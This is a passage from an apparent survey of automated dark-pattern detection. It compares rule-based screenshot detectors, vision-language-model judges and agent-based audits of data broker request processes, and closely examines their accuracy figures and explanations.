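Later studies of cookie banners collected features automatically and had a narrower scope. *Automatic detection of manipulative Consent Management Platforms*, by Pedersen, Guribye and Slavkovik, replaced hand collection with a scraper (a program that extracts data from pages) and used five patterns defined for consent notices. *DarkDialogs*, by Kirkman, Vaniea and Woods (2023), covered ten types of dark pattern and reported 99% accuracy against hand-made labels. Its system collected 2,417 consent dialogs from 10,992 websites and detected 3,744 dark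 patterns.

*When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) also reports 99% accuracy, for a system called UMBRA that checks for 19 types of dark pattern. Under its explicit rules, a banner matches a dark pattern if it covers more than 60% of the window, has a preference switch already on, or has text that scores 50 or less on the Flesch scale, which estimates readability from word and sentence length. Another rule flags an "accept" option that stands out too strongly, using a threshold of about 170 for the difference in greyscale contrast.

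Questions like these are much easier to answer than whether a banner contains "obstruction". Two people can measure how much of the window a banner covers and get the same answer, so the labels and the program tend to agree. Cookie banners also share a purpose and a small set of controls. The 99% figures therefore mean that software can apply concrete definitions to one familiar kind of interface, but they don't show whether those definitions identify manipulation. UMBRA, for instance, flags any banner whose first page lacks a plain definition of cookies, which it looks for using a list of 12 phrases. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the law does not explicitly require such a definition in all cases.

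The contrast rule can miss differences in hue because it compares buttons in greyscale, which keeps only lightness. A green "Accept" button and an equally light grey "Reject" button can therefore appear identical. A program that compares the original colour values, as Hausner and Gertz's does with style information, would detect the difference.

Rules also go out of date. Singh and colleagues kept ten types from earlier research and added nine because banners had changed. Some news sites now charge visitors who refuse tracking (€4 and €36 in two of the paper's examples), and UMBRA looks for this by searching for payment words near consent words. The researchers also had to expand the vocabulary for recognising buttons, because some banners now use phrases such as "I am ok" instead of "accept". Hausner and Gertz had compared the problem to ad blocking, where people must keep updating the lists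 as new forms appear.

Outside cookie banners, thresholds are harder to choose. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) sets them using a pilot study of 500 harmless pages, aiming for a false-positive rate below 5%. Its detector flags elements whose size times colour contrast is more than two standard deviations above the page average. It also flags tasks that take more than three extra clicks, and exit buttons that are less than 30% opaque or lie outside the visible area.

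The large "Continue" button on the subscription page might exceed the first threshold. But "No thanks" would pass the test for exit buttons if the designer had made it pale by using light grey text, which can be fully opaque. Telephone cancellation could also pass, since a phone call adds no clicks.

### How AidUI combines cues from a screenshot

A screenshot avoids the problem of custom code, because a custom switch looks much like a standard one. AidUI, the detector built by Mansur and colleagues, processes each screenshot in four phases:

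1. An object detector looks for six kinds of icon: likes, dislikes, stars, advertising symbols, loading symbols and switches that are on. Each icon suggests one or two types of dark pattern. A star suggests a request for a rating, for example, and a switch that is on suggests a default chosen for the user.
2. Text recognition extracts the words on the screen and the position of each block of text.
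3. The program compares the words with hand-written templates, such as a number followed by "in stock". It then classifies the matching blocks as dark, bright or normal, and compares their width and height with those of nearby blocks.
4. Neighbouring blocks "vote" for a type of dark pattern if their wording, brightness or size fits it. The program combines these scores with the icon results, giving the icons a weight of 20%, and reports at most two types per screen.

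The researchers had few real examples of the icons, so they made their own training data. They pasted each of 16 versions of the six icons, at a random size and position, onto 1,020 app screens. The resulting detector was 91% accurate on images they had held back.

AidUI's developers labelled 501 screenshots from apps and websites to evaluate the whole system. Of these, 258 contained a total of 301 dark patterns and 243 contained none. AidUI reached a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.65. It wrongly flagged 36 of the 243 clean screenshots (15%), mostly for the "default choice" pattern.

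On five of the ten types the average F1 was 0.82. These types were low-stock messages, high-demand messages, limited-time messages, notices of other shoppers' activity, and countdown timers, all of which a program can largely recognise from their wording. For options of unequal prominence, the type closest to the subscription page's buttons, F1 was 0.50 on 13 examples. For default choices it was 0.62 on 111 examples. So a detector designed to use visual information did best on the patterns that needed it least. (The two headline figures also use different averages. The 0.65 weights each type by its number of examples, while the 0.82 treats the five types equally. An equal average over all ten would be about 0.68.)

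The researchers then switched off parts of the analysis to see what each contributed, a procedure called ablation. The table shows the F1 score for each combination.

| Cues in use | All screens | Mobile apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Text and colour | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Text and relative size | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Text, colour and relative size | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

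Comparing sizes made a large difference, especially on mobile apps, where few of the labelled patterns depended on wording alone. It also brought more false alarms. Recall rose from 0.44 with text alone to 0.67 with all the cues, while precision fell from 0.75 to 0.66. Every combination included text, so the experiment does not show how well the visual cues would work on their own.

Colour added little, perhaps partly because of how AidUI measures it. The program converts each block to greyscale and counts the pixels in the lighter and darker halves of the scale. If at least 65% fall in one half, it labels the whole block bright or dark. A yellow "Continue" button and a pale grey link on a white background could both count as bright, although people would see a strong contrast between them.

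On the subscription page, AidUI would have a reasonable chance of catching the unequal buttons from their sizes, if its templates recognise "No thanks" as a refusal. It would probably miss the insurance box, because its icon detector was trained to find switches but not checkboxes, and its published example of wording for a default choice begins with "I agree" or "I consent", which an insurance offer might not contain.

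### UIGuard's rule table and trained object detectors

*Unveiling the Tricks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents UIGuard, a tool for mobile apps that also needs only a screenshot. Its separation between describing the screen and judging it is clearer than AidUI's. The first part extracts six properties: the type and position of each element, its text, the meaning of icons, whether controls such as checkboxes are on, the colours, and which elements belong together. The second part checks these properties against a table of rules.

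Some rules need only words, such as "remove ads", which indicates that users must pay to avoid advertising. Other rules combine text with colour or the state of a control. To report a false hierarchy, the program must find a group of related options that differ strongly in colour, including one that contains a refusal such as "no thanks", "skip" or "not now". Requiring a refusal keeps the program from flagging every page with a prominent button. To detect preselection, it looks for text about notifications, privacy policies or usage data beside a control that is already on.

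UIGuard can recognise a ticked checkbox, but it might still fail to flag the insurance box, because its preselection rule doesn't cover insurance. Adding insurance to the rule's table would fix that. The user may have ticked the box, so Chen and colleagues treat preselection as a borderline case that deserves a warning, and suggest that users could turn such warnings off.

The unequal buttons fit the false hierarchy rule well, since "no thanks" is one of its listed phrases. UIGuard could still miss them at the grouping step. It groups elements by their type, size, position and text, so a large button and a small text link may look too different to be grouped together. It would then never compare their colours. This risk grows as a designer makes the two options more unequal.

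Chen and colleagues tested UIGuard on 6,352 app screens, of which 1,353 contained a total of 1,660 dark patterns. UIGuard correctly classified 93% of screens as either containing a dark pattern or not, compared with 79% for a baseline that labeled every screen as free of them. When UIGuard also classified dark patterns by type, its F1 score was 0.82 averaged over types and 0.79 over all instances.

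These scores are much higher than AidUI's 0.65, but the two systems were tested on different tasks. Small close buttons made up 684 of UIGuard's 1,660 instances, or 41%, and a program can identify such a button from its icon and size. AidUI's dataset included shopping websites and had no separate category for small close buttons. A fair comparison requires running both systems on the same screens, which later researchers have done.

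In a study with 58 participants, UIGuard also raised the share of dark patterns that people recognised from 18.5% to 57.8%. A rule table suits the task of helping people because the program can highlight an element and show which rule it matched. A reviewer who disagrees can see whether the program misread the screen or applied a poor rule.

Both systems use Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family predicts the regions and their labels in a single pass, so it is fast enough to check screens as someone browses. AutoBot also uses object detection.

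A YOLO-based detector trained on labels for components such as "button" and "checkbox" can describe the screen faster, but a separate step must still judge the design. If the labels name dark patterns instead, the detector can learn what a false hierarchy looks like without a written rule, but it needs many labelled examples of each type and can't explain a flag by citing a rule.

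## Vision-language models as judges of screenshots

UIGuard would probably miss the pre-ticked insurance box on the subscription page because its rule table has no entry for insurance. A vision-language model given a screenshot and a general definition of a bad default can apply that definition to insurance, a donation or a magazine without a separate rule for each. But the model can also misperceive the screenshot, and a better definition won't correct that mistake.

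Researchers have built automated judges of screenshots in two ways. Some show a vision-language model the whole screenshot and ask for a verdict. Others use specialised vision software to turn the screenshot into a structured description, which a language model then judges without seeing the image. Most published tests of either design used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

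### Asking for a verdict on the whole image

In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested direct judging on app and website screenshots from earlier datasets and new examples, 3,348 with dark patterns and 3,377 without. When they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, whether a screen contained any dark pattern, it caught 80% of the screens that did, but only 38% of its flags were correct. They also fine-tuned ResNet101, a much older image classifier, on labelled screenshots. It reached an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o.

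This comparison favors ResNet101. The published scores imply that about 48% of its test screens contained dark patterns, compared with about 16% of GPT-4o's. A lower base rate reduces precision. With the same error rates on ResNet101's mix of screens, GPT-4o would have had a precision of about 0.75 and an F1 of about 0.77. The origin of the screenshots may also have helped ResNet101. UIGuard's dataset supplied 82% of the harmless screens but 36% of those with dark patterns. A program that labeled every screen from that dataset harmless, and every other screen as containing a dark pattern, would be right on 73% of the collection. ResNet101 could have learned during training what screens from that dataset look like, but GPT-4o had no such opportunity.

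Shi and colleagues combined the two models in a detector called DPGuard. ResNet101 filters out screens that look harmless, and GPT-4o classifies the dark patterns on the rest. This saves money because the commercial model processes fewer images. However, ResNet101 wrongly filters out 12% of the screens that contain dark patterns, so GPT-4o never processes them.

Naming the type, from a list of 21, turned out to be much harder than finding suspicious screens. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-4o on images, so they tried to improve its instructions through what they call prompt mutation. Each round has four steps:

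1. GPT-4o rewrites the best prompt so far. It may paraphrase the prompt, add an instruction such as checking the colours, or delete one that might mislead.
2. A program compares each new prompt with the original and discards any whose meaning has drifted too far.
3. GPT-4o uses the remaining prompts to classify 100 sample screens, spread evenly across the types.
4. The program ranks the prompts by their errors, keeps the best 15 and starts the next round from the winner.

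After 25 rounds, F1 had risen from 0.50 to 0.53 with every example weighted equally, and from 0.35 to 0.41 with every type weighted equally. Even with the best prompt, about half of the types GPT-4o named were wrong. The instructions had described every type from the start, so unclear definitions were probably not the main obstacle.

The complete system reached an F1 of 0.73 on mobile screens and 0.50 on websites, but these averages count "no dark pattern" as a type. That label made up 42% of the mobile items and scored 0.98. The test also covered nearly the whole collection, apparently including screens used to train ResNet101.

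Scores for the two visible problems on the subscription page were lower. Unequal options had an F1 of 0.65 on mobile screens and 0.44 on websites, and preselected options had 0.55 and 0.28. Disguised advertisements had higher scores, 0.85 and 0.81. For small close buttons on mobile screens, DPGuard scored 0.49 and UIGuard's rules scored 0.94, so a general-purpose model can be worse than a fixed rule at finding and measuring one small icon.

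### Asking about one type at a time

*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the narrower task of checking a screenshot for one type of dark pattern at a time, such as bad defaults. A program searches two academic papers for a relevant definition or example and adds it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then has to list measurable features of the screen, assess them and draw a conclusion. For a settings page with every switch on, the model listed the switches, noted that users would have to act to protect their privacy, and concluded that the page had bad defaults. It also quoted one of the papers.

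Fourteen researchers who had published on dark patterns supplied the ground truth. Three of them judged each screenshot, and all three agreed on 72% of them. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement like Cohen's kappa that allows for more than two labellers, was 0.57.

The paper gives DeceptiLens an overall accuracy of 90.5%, which doesn't fit its other results. Accuracy was 88.7% where the experts were unanimous and 57.1% where they were split, and an overall figure can't be higher than both of its parts. Those two percentages correspond to a test set of 74 screenshots, and readers can work out the counts behind them.

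| Experts' verdict | Screenshots | GPT-4o found the dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Present, unanimous | 38 | 38 |
| Present, two to one | 13 | 11 |
| Absent, two to one | 8 | 7 |
| Absent, unanimous | 15 | 6 |

On these counts, GPT-4o matched the majority on 59 of the 74 screenshots, or 80%. Kocyigit and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the model missed nothing. But it answered yes for 62 of the 74 screenshots, including six that all three experts had cleared, and a model that answers yes this often will miss very little. On the 21 split cases, GPT-4o matched the majority 12 times, while always answering yes would have matched it 13 times. DeceptiLens could therefore help people decide which screens to examine, but a yes answer is weak evidence that a screen is manipulative.

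The narrow question also gives the judge a hint, because someone checking an unfamiliar page wouldn't know in advance that any problem would be a bad default. The researchers acknowledge that asking about any dark pattern would be more realistic, but say they chose the simpler task for the experts' sake and to make the comparison easier.

The screenshots came from research papers and public websites, so GPT-4o's training data may have included some of them. The experts saw no dark pattern in one example from a well-known 2019 paper, while GPT-4o identified hidden costs, as the paper had. GPT-4o may have identified them independently or repeated a published label that the experts no longer accepted.

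In *UX experts vs. AI*, Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) compared models with user experience experts in a different way. They had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, generate 200 interface images in matched pairs with and without dark patterns. They also took 200 screenshots of human-made interfaces from AidUI's dataset. The experts judged the generated images, and the models judged the screenshots.

Matched pairs are a useful control because, if the two images differ only in the dark pattern, an evaluator can't succeed by recognising that a certain kind of shop is usually manipulative. Swapping the sources also keeps people and models from judging their own kind of work. But people and models then see different screens, so a gap between their scores could reflect differences in the screens' difficulty. The human-made screenshots date from 2023 or earlier, so models may again have seen them in training.

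Performance may also depend on the kind of website. Król (2026), in *Automated Detection of Deceptive Design Patterns on University Websites*, compared browser-based tools with approaches that use language models. University sites are large and complicated, and the tools detected only certain dark patterns on them.

### Describing the screen before judging it

AutoBot, the screenshot detector whose labellers agreed so closely, uses the two-stage design. Nayak, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, chose it because models that judged whole images reported dark patterns that weren't there and were poor at locating elements. AutoBot's first stage turns a screenshot into a table called an element map. For the subscription page, three of its rows might look like this, with invented values:

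| Element | Text | Box corners, in pixels | Text height | Background | Text colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked checkbox | Add device insurance, $4 a month | (420, 310), (700, 326) | 16 | White | Dark grey |
| Button | Continue | (420, 380), (760, 404) | 24 | Bright blue | White |
| Text | No thanks | (560, 450), (620, 462) | 12 | White | Pale grey |

To fill in the table, text recognition software finds each block of text and its position. AutoBot uses the block's height as the font size, the most common colour inside it as the background colour and the second most common as the text colour. YOLO object detectors then find buttons, as well as checkboxes, radio buttons and switches in their on or off states. A program matches each control to overlapping or nearby text. The detectors don't cover links, so a "No thanks" link would appear in the table as ordinary text.

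Training the object detectors required many examples of controls with known positions and states. The researchers used AI tools to generate 7,500 websites instead of labelling real pages by hand. The websites' code recorded where every control was and whether it was on. The researchers then varied the style of the controls to produce 62,000 training screenshots. A single detector confused similar controls, such as a switch and a radio button that were both on, so they trained three detectors, each on a different group of controls.

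The three together reached an F1 of 0.91 on more than 1,500 real screenshots, while Molmo, an openly available vision-language model, reached 0.57. Molmo's detections were usually correct, but it found only 42% of the controls.

In the second stage, a language model receives the element map and definitions of the dark patterns. It gives each row a broad category, a specific type and a reason. The researchers first used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. In early trials it caught all the dark patterns but also flagged many harmless elements, so they had a second Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, re-examine the flags. The second model doesn't check websites without any flags, so this step mostly removes false alarms.

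The final test used 1,152 websites. About half came from Mathur and colleagues' list of shops with dark patterns, and the rest were among the 1,000 most popular sites. The researchers labelled 24,397 elements, of which 1,779 were dark patterns. With the Gemini models, AutoBot had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97 at telling dark patterns from harmless elements, for an F1 of 0.93. The next table also shows its F1 for each type of dark pattern, alongside results for two smaller language models, Qwen and T5.

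| Type of dark pattern | Examples | Gemini | Qwen | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 1,779 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Shaming people who decline | 42 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| False scarcity or urgency | 211 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Forced action | 414 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Hidden subscription | 379 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Visual interference, such as terms in tiny print | 48 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
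| Nudge, such as a bright "Accept" and a faint "Reject" | 143 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Trick wording | 190 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Disguised advertisements | 306 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Hidden costs | 28 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Preselection | 18 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

With Gemini, AutoBot did best on types that it can often recognise from wording, but its 0.83 for nudges is still a good result, since detecting them depends on comparing appearances. The language model received only the buttons' sizes and colours in the table, which was apparently enough in most cases. AutoBot scored lowest on preselection because a third of those flags were wrong, although 18 examples are too few for a precise estimate.

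Errors in the first stage seem to have had little effect on accuracy. When a researcher corrected the element types by hand on 200 of the shopping websites before the language model processed them, F1 was 0.92, about the same as for the fully automatic system on all 1,152.

Many of the remaining errors involve context. For example, a site that sells templates for shopping apps may show pictures of its customers' apps that contain promotional text. The map lists that text like any other, and AutoBot often misclassified it as a disguised advertisement. AutoBot also confused nudges with forced action on cookie notices, which lowers the scores for those types but not the score for dark patterns in general.

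The element map also limits what AutoBot can find. Nayak and colleagues left out patterns that appear only over time or across pages. The map doesn't describe pictures. A sad cartoon beside "No thanks" could pressure users emotionally, but the language model would receive only the cartoon's text, if it had any.

AutoBot did much better than DPGuard when the researchers ran both on their websites, but the systems differ in model, prompts and taxonomy as well as design. A fairer test of the two-stage design would give the same model the raw screenshot in one run and the element map in another, with the same definitions in both.

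### Copying the judge into smaller models

A browser extension that warns people about dark patterns may have to analyse screens that show private information, and sending them to a commercial model raises privacy and cost problems. Nayak and colleagues therefore had Gemini label many examples and trained smaller models to reproduce its answers, a process called distillation.

AutoBot with the Gemini models labelled elements on 11,118 websites, and these machine-made labels served as the training data. More than 90% were "non-deceptive". A student model could score well on such data by almost never flagging anything, so the researchers discarded harmless examples at random until they made up about 55%. They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a T5 model with about 700 million. (Some of the popular websites may appear in both the training and test data, which would help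 the students.)

T5 can process only short texts, so it received each element with the four before and the four after it. In the first attempt, it had to give the category and type as one combined answer, and its accuracy stalled at about 48%. Accuracy rose to about 95% when the researchers split this into two tasks. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, so T5 was marked correct when it copied one of Gemini's mistakes.

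On the researchers' own labels, Qwen reached an F1 of 0.84 and T5 0.82 for detecting any dark pattern, fairly close to Gemini's 0.93. The table shows that the gap varied widely by type. Both students kept much of Gemini's ability to recognise urgent or shaming messages, but T5 could barely identify visual interference or nudges. Only 10% of the elements it labelled as nudges were nudges. Qwen did better but found fewer than half of the nudges.

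One likely reason nudges are hard to recognise is that a model has to find two options that belong together and compare their colours and sizes. T5 may not receive the second option if other text separates the two. By contrast, most of the evidence for a message such as "Only 2 left" is in a single row. The training data also contained fewer nudges (1,335) than disguised advertisements (5,980) or hidden subscriptions (3,495). The small number of examples can't fully explain the difficulty, though, because there were even fewer shaming messages, and both student models recognised those fairly well.

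The researchers consider mislabelling the type of dark pattern a minor error, since the user still gets a warning. But a designer needs to know the correct type to repair the page. False alarms may also do some harm by putting users off a fair option. In a study of 151 people who visited mock websites with highlighted dark patterns, 38% said they would change their behaviour after seeing the warnings. The browser extension version of AutoBot uses T5, so ordinary users get the model that is weakest at judging layout.

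### How a misread button becomes a false verdict

Nayak and colleagues illustrate the risk of direct judging with errors by two models from 2025. GPT-4.5 wrongly described the "Reject All" button on a cookie notice as less prominent in colour than the other button. Gemini 2.5 Pro called two buttons visually distinct when they were not. Each model concluded that the notice contained a nudge.

The last step in this reasoning was sound, because a notice with a fainter "Reject All" button would fit the definition, but the models described the screen incorrectly. Real cookie notices often make refusal less prominent, so the models may have described a typical notice instead of the one in the screenshot. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

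An element map reduces this risk. If two buttons have the same measured size and colours, the language model is less likely to call one fainter. But the measurements can also be wrong. Taking the two most common colours in a box works for plain text on a plain background but could give misleading values for a button with a gradient or photograph behind its label.

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models notice what stands out to people. The models were shown images in which one object differed from many similar ones, and had to choose from a list which features, such as colour, size or orientation, set it apart. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.89 on artificial grids of simple shapes but only 0.48 on photographs.

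Telling GPT-4o where the odd object was did not help with the photographs (0.47), so its main difficulty was probably naming the difference. An object in a photograph may differ in several ways at once, and the model was scored on naming them all. Web pages resemble the grids in their flat colours and clean edges. But the "Continue" and "No thanks" options differ in colour, size and shape, as objects in photographs often do, so neither score applies directly to web pages.

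In *DiffSpot*, a more recent study, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of web page screenshots. The models had to list any differences between the two screenshots in each pair. In 3,900 pairs, the researchers had changed one style property of one element, such as its opacity or the roundness of its corners. In the other 500, the screenshots were identical.

As of May 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 40.7% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 31.2% and GPT-5.4 30.5%. Every model identified less than 23% of the subtlest third of the changes.

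Detection rates varied widely with the kind of change. The best models found 70% of changes to wording and 58% of changes to opacity, but at most 27% of changes to colour gradients. Across the 13 kinds of change, the number of pixels that changed did not predict how often models noticed, so it isn't safe to assume that a model will see a larger visual difference more easily.

Finding one small change on a full page is harder than comparing two buttons, and a designer who wants people to press "Continue" will usually make it much brighter. The results apply more directly to the test in which a researcher makes "No thanks" bolder and asks the judge again, because even a 2026 model may miss such a slight change. Asking the model to describe both buttons before giving a verdict would help show whether it noticed the change.

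The identical pairs were used to test for the opposite error, reporting a difference that doesn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error on 1.6% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on 0.4%, and one smaller model on 24.2%. The strongest models therefore rarely invented a difference, but the question was neutral. A prompt about dark patterns suggests that something may be wrong with the page, which may make this error more common.

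Weak perception of single screens also affects judges that follow someone through a task. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), language models checked the screenshots and text that AI agents encountered on the web. Every model identified the dark pattern in at least 63% of the tasks that had one, but a single correct step was enough for a task to count. Accuracy on individual steps ranged from 32% to 71%, and models struggled most when the pattern was not visually obvious or took several actions to avoid.

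### Whether a good explanation shows that the verdict is right

DeceptiLens and AutoBot both explain their verdicts. Each expert who tested DeceptiLens rated five of its explanations from 1 to 5. The median rating was 5 for clarity and correctness, and 4 for completeness and verifiability. These ratings are high given that DeceptiLens disagreed with the expert majority on about a fifth of the screenshots.

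But the published medians combine explanations of right and wrong verdicts, so they could be high even if many explanations were bad. If the experts had given the lowest mark for correctness to every explanation of a wrong verdict and the highest to all the others, the median would still be 5. Separate ratings for the two groups would show whether the experts found explanations of wrong verdicts as convincing as explanations of right ones.

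The experts found several kinds of fault in the explanations. One explanation relied on a checkbox being ticked when, as an expert pointed out, it was not. Another included the claim that a design "may make users feel" a certain way, which the expert considered "so carefully phrased that it might always be true". Some explanations relied on the assumption that a claim on the page was false, although nothing in the screenshot could establish this.

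These faults require different checks. Anyone who can see the page can check whether a box is ticked, so an explanation that mentions the box makes the verdict easier to test. A text-only overseer would have to trust the description. A remark about what users may feel is hard to test without a study.

DeceptiLens also cites research papers. Some experts said the citations made its answers more trustworthy, but one wondered whether a cited paper existed. Kocyigit and colleagues worry that users will accept a citation as a sign of authority without reading the paper. Even an accurate citation supports only the definition of a dark pattern, not the claim that a particular button is faint.

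The experts thought DeceptiLens would be less useful to regulators because it uses research terms and makes no legal argument. Investigators interviewed by Rossi and Parkin wanted a traceable account of a result, and an element map comes somewhat closer to providing one. They could compare the colours and positions it records with the screenshot, but they would still have to assess the language model's judgment themselves.

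An explanation can also be accurate without being the cause of the verdict. When UIGuard reports the rule it matched, that rule produced the flag. In AutoBot's prompt, the category and type come before the reason. If the model writes them in that order, the label is already fixed when the explanation begins. In DeceptiLens the features come first, so they can at least influence the conclusion.

The link is weaker still in the T5 version of AutoBot, which produces the category, type and reason in response to separate requests. When asked for a category, T5 labeled 96% of the harmless elements harmless, but when asked for a type, it labeled only 91% harmless. It must therefore have labeled roughly 1,000 elements harmless in one answer while assigning them a type of dark pattern in another, and the reason it gives might fit either answer.

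Explanations are even less helpful for finding what a judge has missed. Sun and colleagues found that when their agent flagged a dark pattern in a data broker's request process, its explanation was nearly always sound and referred to things that were on the page. Yet its F1 score for hidden information was only 55%, mainly because it missed many cases. A supervisor who read only the explanations attached to flags would overrate the agent.

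People may also rely too much on a judge because it gives explanations. Kocyigit and colleagues discuss ways to counter this, such as delaying the AI's answer or asking people to decide before they see it. On the subscription page, a reviewer would first note which option stands out and whether anything is already selected, then compare these notes with the judge's description. Earlier research suggests such measures reduce overreliance but make a system less acceptable to users.

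## Manipulation that appears only across several steps

When a problem isn't on any one screen, a person can't correct the judge just by looking at the screen, as they could if it had misread a button. The hypothetical subscription page lets members cancel only by telephone, and the surest way to find out how hard that is would be to try it.

### What a single screenshot leaves out

One example is Amazon's process for cancelling a paid Prime membership. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint about it in June 2023. *Getting Trapped in Amazon's "Iliad Flow"* (Gray, Mildner and Gairola, 2023) reconstructs the process from the complaint's screenshots. According to the complaint, "Iliad" was Amazon's own name for the process, after Homer's epic about a long war. Members first had to find the start of the process through the help system.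 They then faced a series of pages that offered to keep their benefits, continue cancelling or send a reminder later. Choosing to keep the benefits or get a reminder ended the process, so members who still wanted to cancel had to start again.

A screenshot detector might flag some of these pages, for example because the reminder button stands out more than the cancel button. But a company may reasonably ask a departing member to confirm once. Much of the obstruction comes from the number of such pages and from having to start over, and no single image shows either. Gray, Mildner and Gairola therefore analyse dark patterns at three levels: within a page, between pages, and across the whole service. Telephone-only cancellation fits the third level, because the company never built a cancellation page. Amazon later settled the case on terms that included a $1 billion civil penalty, according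 to the FTC.

A screenshot doesn't show whether the shopper or the site put an item in the basket, just as it doesn't show who ticked a box. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) simulates a site adding items by altering a test shop's pages while an AI agent is shopping, so that an unrequested donation appears in the basket. To catch this, a detector has to compare the basket before and after each action and look for a change that the action doesn't explain.

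Instructions can also contradict each other. One page of a company's site may invite people to request their personal data by email, while another accepts requests only through a web form. Each page is clear on its own, so a detector that judges pages separately will pass both.

### Auditing a whole process

Sun and colleagues define interaction-level auditing as going through a process from start to finish, recording evidence along the way, and matching the interaction trace to a taxonomy. The evidence must include details such as web addresses and exact wording so that a person can check each finding independently.

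They tested this approach on data brokers, which California law requires to let people request their personal information. The state's public register listed 475 websites, of which 456 were reachable. The researchers chose 100 at random for human labelling. An annotator in California went through each site's request process using their own details, stopping before the final submission, and recorded the screen with spoken commentary.

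The annotators then judged whether the design in each recording violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity. If it did, they classified the dark pattern by how it got in the way of the request. Two people labelled 40 of the sites, reaching substantial agreement on the second 20, and one of them labelled the other 60.

They found 14 types but excluded six that appeared fewer than 20 times, too few for reliable scores. The excluded types include bad defaults, such as the ticked insurance box, and false hierarchy, such as the unequal buttons on the subscription page. The study therefore mainly measures how well an agent detects obstruction and badly presented information.

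The agent used GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to control a Chrome browser through the browser-use software framework. It received screenshots and page code, followed the same procedure as the annotator, and made up details when a form required them to continue. It could retry a failed action up to five times. At the end, it had to mark each of the eight remaining types as present or absent and give the page, wording and action that supported each answer. The audits cost about $0.52 per site, or roughly $240 for all 456 sites.

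### What the role and the examples changed

The researchers compared four prompts on the 100 labelled sites. The first contained the task and definitions of the eight types. The second also described the model as an expert auditor for a regulatory agency. The third added examples of each type, and the fourth added step-by-step reasoning to those examples. The table's last column shows how often the agent's explanation was sound when it had classified a dark pattern correctly.

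| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 78.1% |
| Definitions and role | 49.9% | 73.3% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| Definitions, role and examples | 79.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 95.8% |
| Definitions, role, examples and reasoning | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% | 98.5% |

The auditor role made the agent flag more and find more of the real dark patterns, but half of its flags were now wrong, so F1 hardly changed. The wording may have mattered more than the role itself, because the passage introducing it also asked for "every potential dark pattern". The gain in recall is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 26 percentage points.

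The examples had the opposite effect. Precision rose by 30 points while recall stayed about the same, so they mainly helped the agent recognise what not to flag. Adding reasoning produced the highest scores, but the improvement over examples alone was small enough to be due to chance.

This improvement would probably be smaller on new material, because the researchers based the examples on the same 100 labelled sites they used to test the agent. They grouped the cases of each type into variants and wrote one general scenario for each variant, removing details about particular companies and adding further variants from earlier literature. The agent therefore had an example for every variant the researchers had identified on the test sites. The researchers also used those sites to choose the best prompt.

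Drawing the examples from 50 sites and testing on the other 50 would have shown how well the agent handles obstruction it hasn't seen described. The remaining 356 sites can't be used for this test because nobody labelled them. The 60.5% score with definitions alone doesn't have this problem, although a prompt with examples from other sites might well score higher.

### Evidence on one page and evidence spread over several

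With the best prompt, results varied widely by type.

| Type | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | A form accepts one identifier at a time, so people with several must repeat it | 95.2% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| Visual prominence | A large account-creation banner draws attention from a small request link | 84.0% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| Creating barriers | A form demands a government identity document | 91.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
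| Feedforward ambiguity | A link promises access to personal data but leads to account creation | 94.1% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
| Information without context | Instructions for requests appear only under "Contact Us" | 93.3% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Conflicting information | One page accepts email requests and another accepts only a web form | 95.7% | 71.0% | 81.5% |
| Privacy mazes | Several pages each contain part of the instructions | 61.5% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
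| Hidden information | A link looks like ordinary text, or instructions are in a collapsed section | 85.0% | 40.5% | 54.8% |

The percentages fit a total of 266 dark patterns, of which the agent found 198 and missed 68. Hidden information accounts for 25 of the misses, more than a third.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent does well when the evidence is visible on one page and worse when it has to combine evidence from several. This explanation fits the high scores for added steps and barriers and the low score for privacy mazes. It fits hidden information less well, because a link disguised as plain text is on a single page. The agent may have reached the right page and overlooked the link, or failed to open the section that contained the instructions. It did better on contradictions between pages, finding 22 of 31 with only one false alarm, even though these also require comparing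 pages.

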